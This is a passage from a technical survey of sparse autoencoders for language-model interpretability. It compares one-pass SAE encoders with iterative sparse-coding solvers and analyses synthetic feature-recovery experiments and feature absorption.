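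The same holds for FISTA. Its worst-case bound on the excess objective grows with the squared distance from the starting code to h*. That squared distance is 0.97 from zero and 0.98 from the simple encoder's code, so starting from the encoder's code does not improve the bound. From (1, 0, 0, 0.5) it is 0.02, and 9 steps are enough to guarantee an excess objective of at most 0.001, down from 66.

The Lasso objective is convex and has one minimum when the atoms are in general position, so FISTA converges to the same code whether it starts from zero, the encoder's code or any other point. A good start saves time but cannot make the converged result more accurate. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues started FISTA from the encoder's code in their test with SAE dictionaries, recovery of the true codes did not meaningfully improve. If different starting points had led to different results, at least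 one run would have stopped too early or the solution would not have been unique.

If a solver stops after five steps, its output depends on where the solver starts and is neither the encoder's code nor the Lasso solution. The output also depends on λ, which a TopK SAE does not have. Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) compare full, partial and no amortisation in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*. According to Paper Notes' summary of the paper, they chose λ so that the methods activate latents equally often.

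One can also include the refinement steps in training, so that the dictionary adapts to them. Fujita did this with a hierarchical model of images, in which a LISTA-style encoder produces an initial code and a few ISTA-style steps improve it. In Fujita's tests, the hybrid did better than the encoder alone and ran much faster than long iterative inference.

### Separate encoders for groups of latents

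Sun and colleagues also propose a method without any solver steps, the Local Amortized SAE (LocA-SAE). It groups latents by how varied the activations are that switch them on. The summary on Paper Notes gives the details:

1. Train an ordinary SAE.
2. For each latent, scale the activations on which it is active to length one and average them. The latent's angular variance is one minus the length of that average, so it is 0 if they all point the same way and close to 1 if they point in many directions.
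3. Sort the latents by angular variance into eight groups, and give each its own encoder, copied from the first SAE, and its own TopK budget, for example 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1.
4. Continue training, with one decoder for all groups.

If each group's encoder is a single linear layer, as the summary suggests, the separate encoders add little by themselves. In an ordinary SAE every latent already has its own row and bias, so splitting the rows into eight matrices does not change which scores they can produce. The split does change the competition, because a latent now competes for places only within its group.

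Making latents compete within groups can help. On d1 + 0.5 d4, suppose d1, d2 and d3 form one group, d4 forms another, and each group may activate one latent. The code is then (1, 0, 0, 0.5), because d2 and d3 can no longer take d4's place. The same grouping fails on d1 + 0.5 d2, where the code contains only d1, with a coefficient of 1.4. Active latents still do not lower each other's scores, so the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues applies to this design too. Angular variance also does not measure overlap between atoms, so overlapping latents may land in different groups. Sun and colleagues nevertheless report improvements on several known faults of SAEs, possibly because of the regrouped competition.

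### What each method costs

The table gives the number of multiplications per activation, in units of one encoder pass, for dense matrices, 50 active atoms and a dictionary with eight times as many atoms as dimensions.

| Method | Cost | Suits a graphics processor | Learned from data | What the output minimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | 1 | yes | encoder and dictionary | nothing for the single input |
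| LocA-SAE | 1 | yes | encoders and dictionary | nothing for the single input |
| One hidden layer as wide as the dictionary | 9 | yes | encoder and dictionary | nothing for the single input |
| Encoder plus 5 ISTA steps | 11 | yes | encoder and dictionary | partway to the Lasso |
| LISTA, 3 iterations | 25 | yes | encoder, from exact codes | an approximation to the Lasso code |
| Matching pursuit | 50 | yes | dictionary, in MP-SAE | error in each step, not overall |
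| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 50, plus 50 refits | poorly | nothing | error on the atoms it chose |
| Gradient pursuit | 150 | yes | nothing | roughly the same |
| FISTA, 100 steps | 200 | yes | dictionary, in alternation | the Lasso, up to a tolerance |

Storing the inner products between all pairs of atoms avoids much of this computation, because matching pursuit then needs a full pass only for its first step. Each later step updates the scores by subtracting a multiple of one stored column. With 4,096 dimensions, 50 updates add only about 1% to the computation of a pass. Gregor and LeCun's fastest solver, coordinate descent, uses the same trick. At 32-bit precision, the stored table takes about 4 gigabytes for 32,768 atoms but about 4 terabytes for a million. The steps must also run one after another, so a 50-step pursuit takes longer than its number of multiplications suggests, although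 a graphics processor can handle many activations at once.

The last column matters when comparing codes. The optimality conditions for a Lasso code require each active atom to have an inner product of exactly λ with the residual. A code from orthogonal matching pursuit fails this check for any positive λ, even when it is the true code, because refitting makes those inner products zero. Even a perfect pursuit code therefore differs from h* by the amount of the Lasso's shrinkage. Comparing supports avoids this problem, as does refitting the Lasso's active atoms by least squares before measuring the distance.

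## How large is the gap when the true features are known?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers measure recovery on synthetic data. They choose the feature directions, draw random sparse codes, multiply the two to get activations, and score each method's codes against the true ones, usually with the MCC. The amortisation gap in these experiments is a difference in the recovery of true features, not in the objective. It is about 0.1 in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments and around 0.5 in those of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who also investigated whether the encoder or the dictionary causes it.

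### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues generated 8-dimensional activations from 16 features, with exactly 3 active at a time. They compared the SAE encoder with MLP encoders, with inference-time optimisation (gradient descent on the Lasso objective, starting from the SAE's codes) and with sparse coding, which learns its own dictionary. They repeated the experiments with a Zipf distribution, in which a few features are common and strong while most are rare and weak.

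| Given to the methods | Best method | Lead over the SAE encoder | MCC reached, equal frequencies | MCC reached, Zipf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True codes, as training targets | MLP | about 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| True dictionary | inference-time optimisation | more than the MLP's lead of nearly 10% | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neither | sparse coding | over 10% | 0.7–0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |

With sixteen features, a lead of 0.1 could mean that the better method tracks every feature slightly more closely or that it finds one or two features the SAE misses altogether.

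A skewed (Zipf) distribution makes the task easier when the methods are given the codes or the dictionary, probably because the encoder mostly receives the same few combinations. It makes the task harder when they have to learn the dictionary, because rare features appear in few examples and the MCC counts them as much as common ones. Sparse coding still led, but by less.

Part of inference-time optimisation's lead may come from its objective rather than from the extra computation. In the setting with the true dictionary, the SAE and the MLP minimise reconstruction error alone, according to the paper's formula, while inference-time optimisation also has an L1 penalty. Many non-negative codes on 16 atoms can reconstruct an 8-dimensional activation, and minimising reconstruction error alone doesn't favour the sparse ones.

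The sparse coding method, however, was weaker than an exact solver. It found codes by gradient descent, and none of its coefficients reached zero. When O'Neill and colleagues alternated dictionary updates with LARS, which solves the Lasso exactly, they got better codes and better atoms. Sparse coding's 10% lead over the SAE therefore probably understates the gap between an SAE and exact sparse coding.

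The absolute MCC values are harder to interpret. The feature strengths come from a standard normal distribution, so half of them should be negative, but a ReLU coefficient can't be negative. A latent that returned every positive strength exactly, and zero otherwise, would correlate with its feature at only about 0.73. Some of the scores are slightly higher than that, so the runs may have used the absolute values of the strengths.

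The problem is also close to the limit of what the Lasso can do. David Donoho and Jared Tanner's 2009 phase-transition results give the number of dimensions that L1 minimisation needs to recover typical codes with a large random dictionary. With 3 of 16 features active, it needs about 7.9 dimensions if the coefficients can have either sign and 6.3 if they can't be negative, and the experiment has 8. In a problem this small the transition is gradual, so even an exact solver with the true dictionary would get some codes wrong. When O'Neill and colleagues varied the number of features and dimensions, with 3 or 9 features active, sparse coding beat the SAE almost everywhere, and by the most where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible.

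A larger test used 1,000 features, 200 dimensions, 20 active features and 500,000 samples. The Lasso needs only about 104 dimensions for this problem, so it is comfortably solvable. The MLPs' lead over the SAE encoder grew slightly. But the test covered only encoders trained on the true codes, so it shows that the SAE encoder falls short of an MLP without measuring how far either is from a solver.

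When the methods in the small test had to learn the dictionary, the MLP's atoms matched the true ones about 10% better than the SAE's, although both had the same linear decoder. The better encoder seems to have helped training find better atoms, which matters for the later dispute.

### When features appear in new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested codes on combinations of features that never occur in training. They used a random dictionary and drew feature strengths uniformly between 0 and 1. In the training data, whenever feature 1 is active, the other active features come from the first half of the list. In the test data, feature 1 is always active and the others come from the second half. Besides computing the MCC, they gave each method's codes to a simple classifier to decide whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5, which is true half the time in the test data.

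They compared these methods:

- FISTA with the true dictionary, which shows what an exact solver can achieve.
- DL-FISTA, which learns a dictionary by alternating FISTA with dictionary updates.
- SAEs with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and matching-pursuit encoders.
- Linear probes, which are linear maps from the activation, trained on the true answers.

FISTA with the true dictionary solved the problem at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. Its MCC was at least 0.95, though the paper's conclusion gives a minimum of 0.83. The classifier was about 97% accurate on new combinations.

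Linear probes do much worse, and a small case shows why. Take three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane, and train a probe to detect whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5, using inputs that contain features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3. A probe can do this perfectly. Its boundary has to run parallel to feature 2's direction, so that adding feature 2 never changes the answer. Now test it on features 1 and 3 together. Feature 3 pushes the activation back towards the boundary, and if feature 1's direction is twice as long as the other two, the probe gives the right answer for a strong feature 1 only when

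h₁ > 0.5 + 0.5h₃

It misses half of the cases in which feature 1 is strong, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a general formula for this accuracy that gives the same value. All the errors are misses, which would be worse than false alarms if feature 1 stood for something dangerous.

In experiments with up to 500 features, the classifier using DL-FISTA's codes reached 92% on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. The SAEs' codes were no better than the raw activations.

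### How the scores change with size and data

The SAEs' shortfall is clearest when the number of dimensions varies. With 50 to 200 features (N) and 3 to 10 active (k), FISTA with the true dictionary jumps to a nearly perfect MCC once the number of dimensions passes about 2k ln(N/k). DL-FISTA needs slightly more dimensions to make the same jump. The SAEs' MCC also improves, but it levels off between 0.2 and 0.5, even with plenty of dimensions for exact recovery.

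More data didn't help the SAEs much. With 100 features, 10 active and 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to about 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed around 0.35 to 0.45 up to 100,000 samples, while the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. All the SAEs used the same optimiser settings, and the JumpReLU SAE's decline with more data probably reflects poor tuning, so it may be weak evidence about the encoder itself.

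DL-FISTA also fails as the number of features grows. Its MCC falls to about 0.3 at 10,000 features, though it still does about as well on new combinations of features as on familiar ones. The linear probe's MCC drops below 0.1. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning the dictionary is the bottleneck for every unsupervised method.

A simpler explanation for the results at the larger sizes, however, is that there were too few training samples. The runs with more features still used only 5,000. With 10 features active per sample, each feature appears about 500 times if there are 100 features, but only about 10 times if there are 5,000, and 5 times if there are 10,000. In the experiment that varied the amount of training data, DL-FISTA reached an MCC of only 0.5 when each feature appeared about 10 times, and needed about 100 appearances to reach 0.98. At that rate, 5,000 features would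 need roughly 50,000 samples. That experiment used only 100 features, so we can't tell from it whether DL-FISTA would succeed at the larger sizes with more samples. SAEs for language models usually train on many millions of activations.

### FISTA on the SAE's own dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault with the control mentioned earlier, which replaces the encoder with FISTA on the SAE's own dictionary. They ran FISTA for 100 iterations, starting from either zero or the encoder's code. If the dictionary were good and the encoder bad, FISTA should score nearly as well with the SAE's dictionary as with the true one.

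The encoder and both versions of FISTA scored between about 0.15 and 0.4, while DL-FISTA, which learned its own dictionary from the same data, reached 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems. Rescaling the SAEs' atoms to the right lengths made no difference, so the error lies in their directions. No solver can find the true code if the dictionary doesn't contain the true atoms, so this control shows that replacing the encoder after training is not enough.

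The choice of λ weakens the result a little. FISTA used λ = 0.1, whereas the SAEs were trained with λ = 0.0001. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried other values, FISTA on the SAE's dictionary did best at about 0.5 for most SAE types. At 5,000 features it then reached an MCC of about 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the encoder. This closes only about a fifth of the gap between the encoder and FISTA with the true dictionary, which reaches 0.95.

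The very low sparsity penalty in SAE training could explain many of the bad atoms. On small problems, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents, although only 10 of 100 features were present. With 90 atoms active in 47 dimensions, almost any dictionary can reconstruct the activation, so minimising reconstruction error does little to steer training toward the true atoms. A one-pass encoder trained with a stronger penalty might be sparse enough to avoid this problem.

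TopK fixes the number of active latents, so it can't fail in this way, and it is the exception in these results. With 100 features, its atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and 90% of them were close, but only about half of the latents its encoder activated were right. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues initialised DL-FISTA with the TopK dictionary, the MCC on new combinations was 0.87 before the first dictionary update. The TopK SAE's own codes scored only 0.35 to 0.45 in the experiment on training data, which used the same number of features and dimensions. The runs may differ in other ways, but if the scores are comparable, replacing the encoder with FISTA roughly doubled the score. That would mean that where the dictionary is good, most of the remaining error comes from the encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

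*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives independent evidence that TopK SAEs can learn the true features. The experiment had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch instead of to each input, and Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. TopK found nearly all the true features when every feature was equally common. When frequencies varied, all the SAEs found only the most frequent features, and TopK again did best.

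According to the phase-transition formula, L1 minimisation would need about 117 dimensions to recover non-negative codes in this problem, but only 100 are available. TopK apparently learned the right atoms, although even a solver given the true dictionary would usually fail to find the exact codes. Learning a good dictionary therefore doesn't always require accurate inference.

### Support precision at 5,000 features

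Barin-Pacela and colleagues also paired latents with features and compared the latents each SAE activates with the features present. Precision is the share of active latents whose paired feature is present, and recall is the share of present features whose paired latent is active. The last column is the product of the first two. With 5,000 features, 10 of them active, the results are very poor.

| SAE | Active latents | Precision | Present features found, out of 10 |
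|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 120 | 0.009 | about 1 |
| JumpReLU | about 300 | 0.005 | about 1.5 |
| TopK | about 10 | 0.03 | about 0.3 |

Recomputing the coefficients by least squares on the same latents lowered the MCC for ReLU and JumpReLU, as expected if the support is wrong.

The paper presents these figures as the reason the encoder fails, but precision only measures the encoder if each latent has a true feature to match. At 5,000 features, the learned atoms had cosines of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. If the paper used its usual formula, there were about 125 dimensions. Among 5,000 random directions in 125 dimensions, the closest to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.32. So the SAEs' atoms were no closer to the true features than random directions, and pairing them with features means very little. The same is true of DL-FISTA, whose atoms had a cosine of about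 0.25.

At this size, the frozen-dictionary control is a weak test of the encoder, because both the encoder and FISTA use atoms that contain almost no information. The MCC may also be inflated. Each feature is active on only one input in 500, so unless the test set is large, some of the 5,000 latents will correlate with it by chance. That might be how an SAE with a precision below 1% still gets an MCC of 0.25.

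Some of the paper's captions also disagree with its text. According to the text, TopK's atoms are good at 100 features but not at larger sizes, while according to the captions, they keep a cosine above 0.9 and a precision of about 0.5 at all sizes. The text matches the figures for 5,000 features, and the captions match the small problem.

### Two abstracts with opposite conclusions

Barin-Pacela and colleagues' paper has two different abstracts. In the proceedings of UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI, in August 2026, they write that the amortisation gap "dominates all other error sources", and that a solver at test time substantially improves results on new combinations, "even when using a dictionary learned by an SAE". In the abstract listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, they attribute the same failure to dictionary learning, not amortisation. They also give this second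 explanation in the description of their code, *Compositional Sparse OOD* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which they published with the precomputed results.

The full paper with the second abstract keeps parts of the first explanation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues still call the encoder the bottleneck in the part on the number of dimensions. In the appendix, they report that running FISTA on the SAE's dictionary "consistently" improves on the SAE, most of all on new combinations, and according to a caption it closes part of the gap. For TopK and JumpReLU, they report modest gains in how well the single best latent separates strong from weak cases of feature 1.

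These statements conflict less than they seem to from the abstracts. Running FISTA on the SAE's dictionary helps somewhat, by an amount that depends on λ, the metric and the type of SAE, but it helps far less than a good dictionary does. Which of these findings to treat as the main result is partly a matter of emphasis, but the frozen-dictionary control favours the importance of the dictionary for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on small problems.

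One appendix experiment supports the encoder explanation more strongly than its authors suggest. They used three features in two dimensions, as in the probe example, and gave the SAE encoder an extra hidden layer with 256 units. The larger encoder recovered the codes almost perfectly for the pairs of features in its training data, but it assigned every input from the withheld pair to a pair it had seen in training. A linear decoder can reconstruct inputs from correct codes only if its atoms are also correct, so this SAE must have had a nearly perfect dictionary. A non-negative solver with that dictionary would recover the withheld pair, because the regions that the three pairs can reach don't overlap in the paper's example. The error therefore came from the encoder alone, and was caused by its training data rather than its size.

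### How a fixed encoder could spoil the dictionary

The frozen-dictionary control compares encoders after training has finished, when the encoder has already influenced the dictionary. During training, the decoder has to reconstruct activations from whatever codes the encoder produces. For given codes ĥ, the atoms that minimise the squared error are

D = E[yĥᵀ] (E[ĥĥᵀ])⁻¹

where E is the average over the training data. This is an ordinary least-squares regression of the activation on the codes. If the codes are right, it returns the true atoms. If the codes contain systematic errors, the regression changes the atoms to make up for them.

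The atoms in the earlier example are d1 = (1, 0) and d2 = (0.8, 0.6). If the encoder's rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), then when feature 2 is present alone with strength 1, latent 1 returns 0.8 and latent 2 returns 0.6. The best decoder for these codes has the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1). It reconstructs every activation perfectly, but its second atom is 53 degrees away from feature 2.

If we discard the encoder and run the Lasso on this dictionary with λ = 0.1, it returns (0.7, 0.5) for feature 2 alone. This is the encoder's answer with some shrinkage, and it has the same error, a nonzero coefficient for feature 1. With the true dictionary, the Lasso would return (0, 0.9). In the control, replacing the encoder would therefore make no difference, and we would attribute the error to the dictionary, although the encoder shaped the dictionary during training.

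In this small case, training could still recover the true atoms. The wrong code has an L1 norm of 1.4 and the right one has a norm of 1, so a large enough penalty would favour the true atoms, though at λ = 0.0001 the difference in penalty is negligible. With two atoms in two dimensions, an encoder can also compute the right code exactly. With more atoms than dimensions, some cross-talk always remains, so the decoder has encoder errors to fit whatever the penalty.

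A dictionary can also be wrong when the encoder is perfect. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that when features are correlated and the SAE's L0 is set too low, the atoms mix correlated features, even if the true features are orthogonal. If an SAE can use only one latent where two features often occur together, the best single atom is a blend of both. Training with an exact solver under the same limit would produce the same blend, so a poor dictionary doesn't prove that amortisation caused the errors.

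### What would settle it

The cleanest test would be to train several dictionaries on the same data, with the same penalty, starting atoms and number of updates, and vary only how the codes are computed during training: one encoder pass, one pass followed by a few ISTA steps, or FISTA run to convergence. The same solver would then compute codes with each finished dictionary. If the atoms got closer to the true ones as inference during training improved, the one-pass encoder would be a cause of the bad dictionary, even though replacing it after training helps little.

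A second test would start an SAE at the true dictionary and continue training. If the atoms moved away, the SAE's objective would favour wrong atoms. If they stayed, the difficulty would be finding them from a random start.

Existing experiments come close to the first test, but DL-FISTA differs from an SAE in how it updates the atoms as well as in how it infers codes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran DL-FISTA from the dictionaries of finished SAEs, again with 100 features. Starting from the TopK dictionary, the MCC rose from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds of updates, while a random start took about 50 rounds to reach the same MCC. Starting from the ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries saved about 20 to 50 rounds. All the starting points ended at the same MCC, so the data contained enough information to find the right atoms and the SAEs had not used it. This suggests that the problem lies in how SAEs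 train, but it doesn't single out the encoder.

Vafaii and colleagues' model runs a randomly chosen number of inference steps on each batch and updates the decoder only after the last one. As described earlier, removing the interaction between latents made its dictionary worse, which is what one would expect if cross-talk in the codes damages the atoms. The model also differs from SAEs in other ways, so comparing it with standard SAEs is less direct than comparing it with the version without this interaction.

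Better inference during training doesn't guarantee better atoms. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested SAEs on large synthetic datasets with correlated, hierarchical and overlapping features. SAEs trained with matching pursuit reconstructed the activations better by fitting the interference between overlapping features, without learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more expressive encoders can easily overfit. A training comparison like the one described above would therefore need to score the atoms themselves, because reconstruction error alone would have favoured the matching-pursuit SAEs.

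## Which features and inputs does the encoder get wrong most often?

Scores such as the MCC average over all features, so they don't show how unevenly errors are distributed. Four situations stand out: when atoms overlap, when features imply one another, when features are weak, and when the dictionary has fewer latents than the network has features. The encoder causes only some of these errors. As in the previous section, an error comes from the encoder if it disappears when an exact solver uses the SAE's dictionary. Otherwise it comes from the dictionary, which depends on the training objective, the data and possibly the encoder used in training.

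### Overlapping atoms

People use "correlated" both for atoms that point in similar directions and for features that tend to occur together. Overlap between atoms is enough to cause errors, even if the features occur independently.

For the simplest encoder, with the atoms as rows and a bias of −λ, the KKT conditions give the size of the error. Every active atom has an inner product of λ with the residual, so

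dᵢ·y − λ = hᵢ* + Σⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)hⱼ*, summing over the other active atoms j

The left side is the encoder's coefficient and hᵢ* is the exact one, so the sum is the error. This error depends on the strengths of the other features, not on that of feature i. Suppose two atoms have an inner product of 0.8 and exact coefficients of 2 and 0.2. The encoder overstates the first by 0.16, or 8%, and the second by 1.6, which is eight times its value. The encoder therefore errs most on weak features that occur with a strong, overlapping one.

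Training tilts the encoder's rows to cancel the overlaps between atoms that matter most in the training data. This moves the errors to rarer inputs, including the new combinations of features that Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested. An exact solver with the same dictionary removes these errors, so the encoder causes them. When atoms are nearly identical, however, a little noise can change even the exact code, so those errors come from the dictionary.

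### Features that imply one another

The feature "is the word *short*" never occurs without the feature "starts with S". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs handle such pairs badly. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent activates on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" activates instead, and its atom includes part of the "starts with S" direction. The paper calls this feature absorption.

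A small example shows why this happens. Let the orthogonal unit vectors p and c be the directions of the parent feature ("starts with S") and the child feature ("short"). The only activations are p and p + c. The table compares two dictionaries, ignoring shrinkage.

| Dictionary | Code for p | Code for p + c | L1 norm for p + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

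Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the second. TopK also favours the second dictionary, because that dictionary needs only one latent for p + c.

An exact solver doesn't help here. With the second dictionary and λ = 0.1, the Lasso code for p + c is (0, 1.31). The residual's inner product with p is 0.07, which is below λ, so a parent latent of zero satisfies the optimality conditions.

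To match this, the encoder must use a linear score to turn the parent latent off on p + c. The row p fails because it gives a score of 1 on both p and p + c. The row w must satisfy w·p = 1 and w·(p + c) ≤ 0, so w·c ≤ −1. The shortest such row is p − c. For the child latent, the row √2c gives 0 on p and 1.41 on p + c.

With these rows, a single pass gives the same codes as the table, and suitable biases can also reproduce the Lasso's shrinkage. The amortisation gap is then zero in both the objective and the code, but the code still omits a feature that is present. Mencattini and colleagues describe the drawback of amortisation as the restriction to codes that the encoder can produce. That drawback is absent here because the encoder can produce the exact codes. The encoder's limited form does not force the absorption either, because with the first dictionary the rows p and c would recover both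 features. Training moves away from that solution because it has a higher loss.

The two methods differ if the child appears without its parent. For the activation c, this encoder returns (0, 1.41), which reconstructs p + c and so wrongly includes the parent. The exact code is about (0, 0.71), which still describes c poorly but uses half the coefficient. The encoder's error arises partly because the dictionary has no atom for c alone and partly because the encoder makes the nearest atom's coefficient too large.

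Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which absorption varies from none (δ = 0) to complete (δ = 1). The encoder rows are p − δc and c, and the atoms are p and c + δp. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the L1 norm on p + c is 2 − δ. Their second atom is longer than one, which exaggerates the reduction in L1 compared with an SAE that has unit-length atoms. Rescaling the atom to unit length changes the L1 norm to (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ increases from 0 to 1. *C²R* (2026) includes a similar lemma for both L1 and TopK. The lemma concerns sparsity constraints on each sample, so it applies to a solver as much as to an encoder.

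*Broken Latents*, a post about toy models, reports that tying the encoder rows to the atoms removes absorption in the simple case. A parent latent with the row p scores 1 on both activations above, so no threshold can turn it off on only one of them. The more restricted encoder thus gives better features here. If amortisation caused absorption, one would expect the opposite. But tied JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B still showed problematic patterns.

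### Partial absorption

Absorption is usually incomplete when features vary in strength, as real features do. In one of Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments, the parent feature's strength varied while the child feature's stayed at 1.

| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
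| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers fit the formula with δ = 0.78. The child's atom contains 0.78 of the parent direction for each unit of the child, and the parent latent supplies the remainder, or nothing if the parent is weaker than 0.78. The length √(1 + 0.78²) is 1.27, which matches the child latent's activation. An exact solver with a very small λ would return nearly the same code, so partial absorption also comes from the dictionary.

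Even when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs with both features.

In the Gemma example, the atom of the "short" latent has a cosine of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But on the token "short" the latent activates about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it contributes about as much of the probe's direction. Removing the latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. This effect mostly disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first took the probe's direction out of the latent's contribution.

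They then measured how often this happens across hundreds of SAEs:

1. Find the latents that together best predict a given first letter.
2. Collect the tokens on which all of these latents are off although a probe on the activation gets the letter right.
3. Estimate how much each active latent affects the model's answer.
4. Count absorption if the most influential latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next one's by at least 1.

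The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of tokens the probe gets right. It was higher for wider and sparser SAEs. Chanin and colleagues expect it to be an underestimate, because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorption or where the main latent is weakly active. It would include only the last row of the table above.

### Does better inference reduce absorption?

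Contrary to what the small case suggests, Sun and colleagues attribute absorption to amortised inference. They attribute three other faults to it as well: feature splitting (one concept spread over several latents), dead latents (which almost never activate) and dense latents (which activate on a large share of inputs).

In their first study, Sun and colleagues followed ReLU and TopK SAEs through training. The figures here come from Paper Notes' summary of their paper. They measured splitting by ΔF1, the improvement in a probe's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) when it can use two latents instead of one. Late in training, a ReLU SAE with a strong penalty had 35% dead latents, a ΔF1 of 0.50 and an absorption rate of 92%. TopK had fewer dense latents, but its absorption and splitting also tended to rise with sparsity.

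Sun and colleagues found that the average amortisation gap, measured in the objective, shrank during training without a matching improvement in these faults. They conclude that a good trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity doesn't guarantee clean features. This is true, but it also counts against amortisation as the main cause of the faults. If absorption lowers the loss, an SAE can get better at its objective while absorbing more.

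The second study kept the decoder fixed and compared the encoder alone, semi-amortised inference and a solver that starts from scratch for each input, all at matched sparsity. The table also includes LocA-SAE, the researchers' own one-pass design with grouped encoders. NMSE is the squared reconstruction error relative to the size of the activations.

| SAE | Inference | NMSE | Dead latents | ΔF1 | Absorption rate |
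|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK | encoder only | 1.499 | 31% | 0.053 | 22.5% |
| Pythia, TopK | encoder plus ISTA | 0.087 | 2% | 0.036 | 13.4% |
| Pythia, LocA-SAE | grouped encoders | 0.427 | 0% | 0.013 | 5.5% |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | encoder only | 0.341 | 10% | 0.032 | 92.3% |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | encoder plus ISTA | 0.236 | 9% | 0.001 | 0.0% |

Refinement improved every measure, but the Pythia baseline is suspiciously bad. On the usual definition of NMSE, an SAE that always output zero would score about 1, so an encoder at 1.5 does worse than that. Much of the gain on Pythia may come from correcting a faulty baseline. The fall in dead latents is also hard to interpret, because a solver can activate any atom that overlaps with the residual, even one whose latent the encoder never turns on, and that atom need not correspond to a feature.

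The Gemma result is harder to explain if absorption is in the dictionary, because better inference on the same dictionary reduces absorption from 92% to zero.

One explanation is the way they measure absorption. According to the summary, the rate depends on whether related latents activate while the main latent is inactive, so, like the original metric, it treats the main latent as either on or off. In the partially absorbing dictionary above, with parent and child both at strength 1, the best code is about (0.22, 1.27). A JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 0.3 for the parent latent returns (0, 1.27), which counts as absorption. A few ISTA steps with λ = 0.01 bring the code close to (0.21, 1.26), which does not count. The solver corrects an encoder error and improves the reconstruction, but the child's atom still represents nearly four-fifths of the parent's strength.

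Two other results fit this explanation. With a BatchTopK SAE, increasing the number of ISTA steps from 5 to 50 cut the NMSE from 0.477 to 0.046, yet the absorption rate went from 11.0% to 12.1%. If inference error caused the remaining absorption, it should have kept falling. And LocA-SAE had less absorption than the refined codes, even though it uses a single pass and reconstructs worse. (It also fine-tunes the decoder, so its dictionary differs.)

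A solver that starts from zero can also lower the count by stopping early. In the fully absorbed case with λ = 0.1, ISTA started from zero keeps the parent latent active for 13 steps and turns it off at step 14. If it starts from the encoder's code (0, 1.41), it never turns the parent latent on.

The two findings are compatible because the objective puts absorption into the dictionary, and the encoder adds to the measured rate by dropping the small coefficient that the parent latent should still have. Sun and colleagues' experiment is good evidence for the second effect, but it doesn't show that absorption originates in amortisation. The graded metric that Chanin and colleagues describe would separate the two effects. It lets the main latent be weakly active and compares how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. If refinement left those relative contributions almost unchanged,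 most of the absorption would come from the dictionary.

### Weak features

Every sparse method drops some weak features by design, through its penalty or its limit on active latents. An exact solver for the same objective would drop them too.

The encoder also misses stronger features, because its threshold has to be higher than the cross-talk. In the earlier example with a million random atoms in 4,096 dimensions and 100 features active at strength 1, the cross-talk is typically about 0.16. If the atoms serve as encoder rows, the threshold has to be about 0.74 to allow an average of one false activation per input. A feature of strength 0.3 would then exceed the threshold on only about one in 400 of the inputs where it is active. Without noise and with a small enough λ, the Lasso would normally find that feature, because 4,096 dimensions are enough for it to recover this many active features.

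The encoder's cutoff also depends on which other features are present. Suppose two atoms have an inner product of −0.5 and λ is 0.1. The simple encoder detects feature 2 only if its strength exceeds 0.1 plus half the strength of feature 1. This cutoff is 0.6 when feature 1 has strength 1, and 1.6 when it has strength 3. The encoder is therefore most likely to miss weak features on inputs that also contain a strong one. These misses come from the encoder, since the Lasso's cutoff is 0.2 in both cases.

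A latent can be weakly active even when its feature is strong. Under partial absorption, the parent latent had a coefficient of 0.22 while its feature was at full strength, and an exact solver would have given the same coefficient. The next section covers differences between encoder and solver on small coefficients in language models, which can therefore have several causes.

### Too few latents

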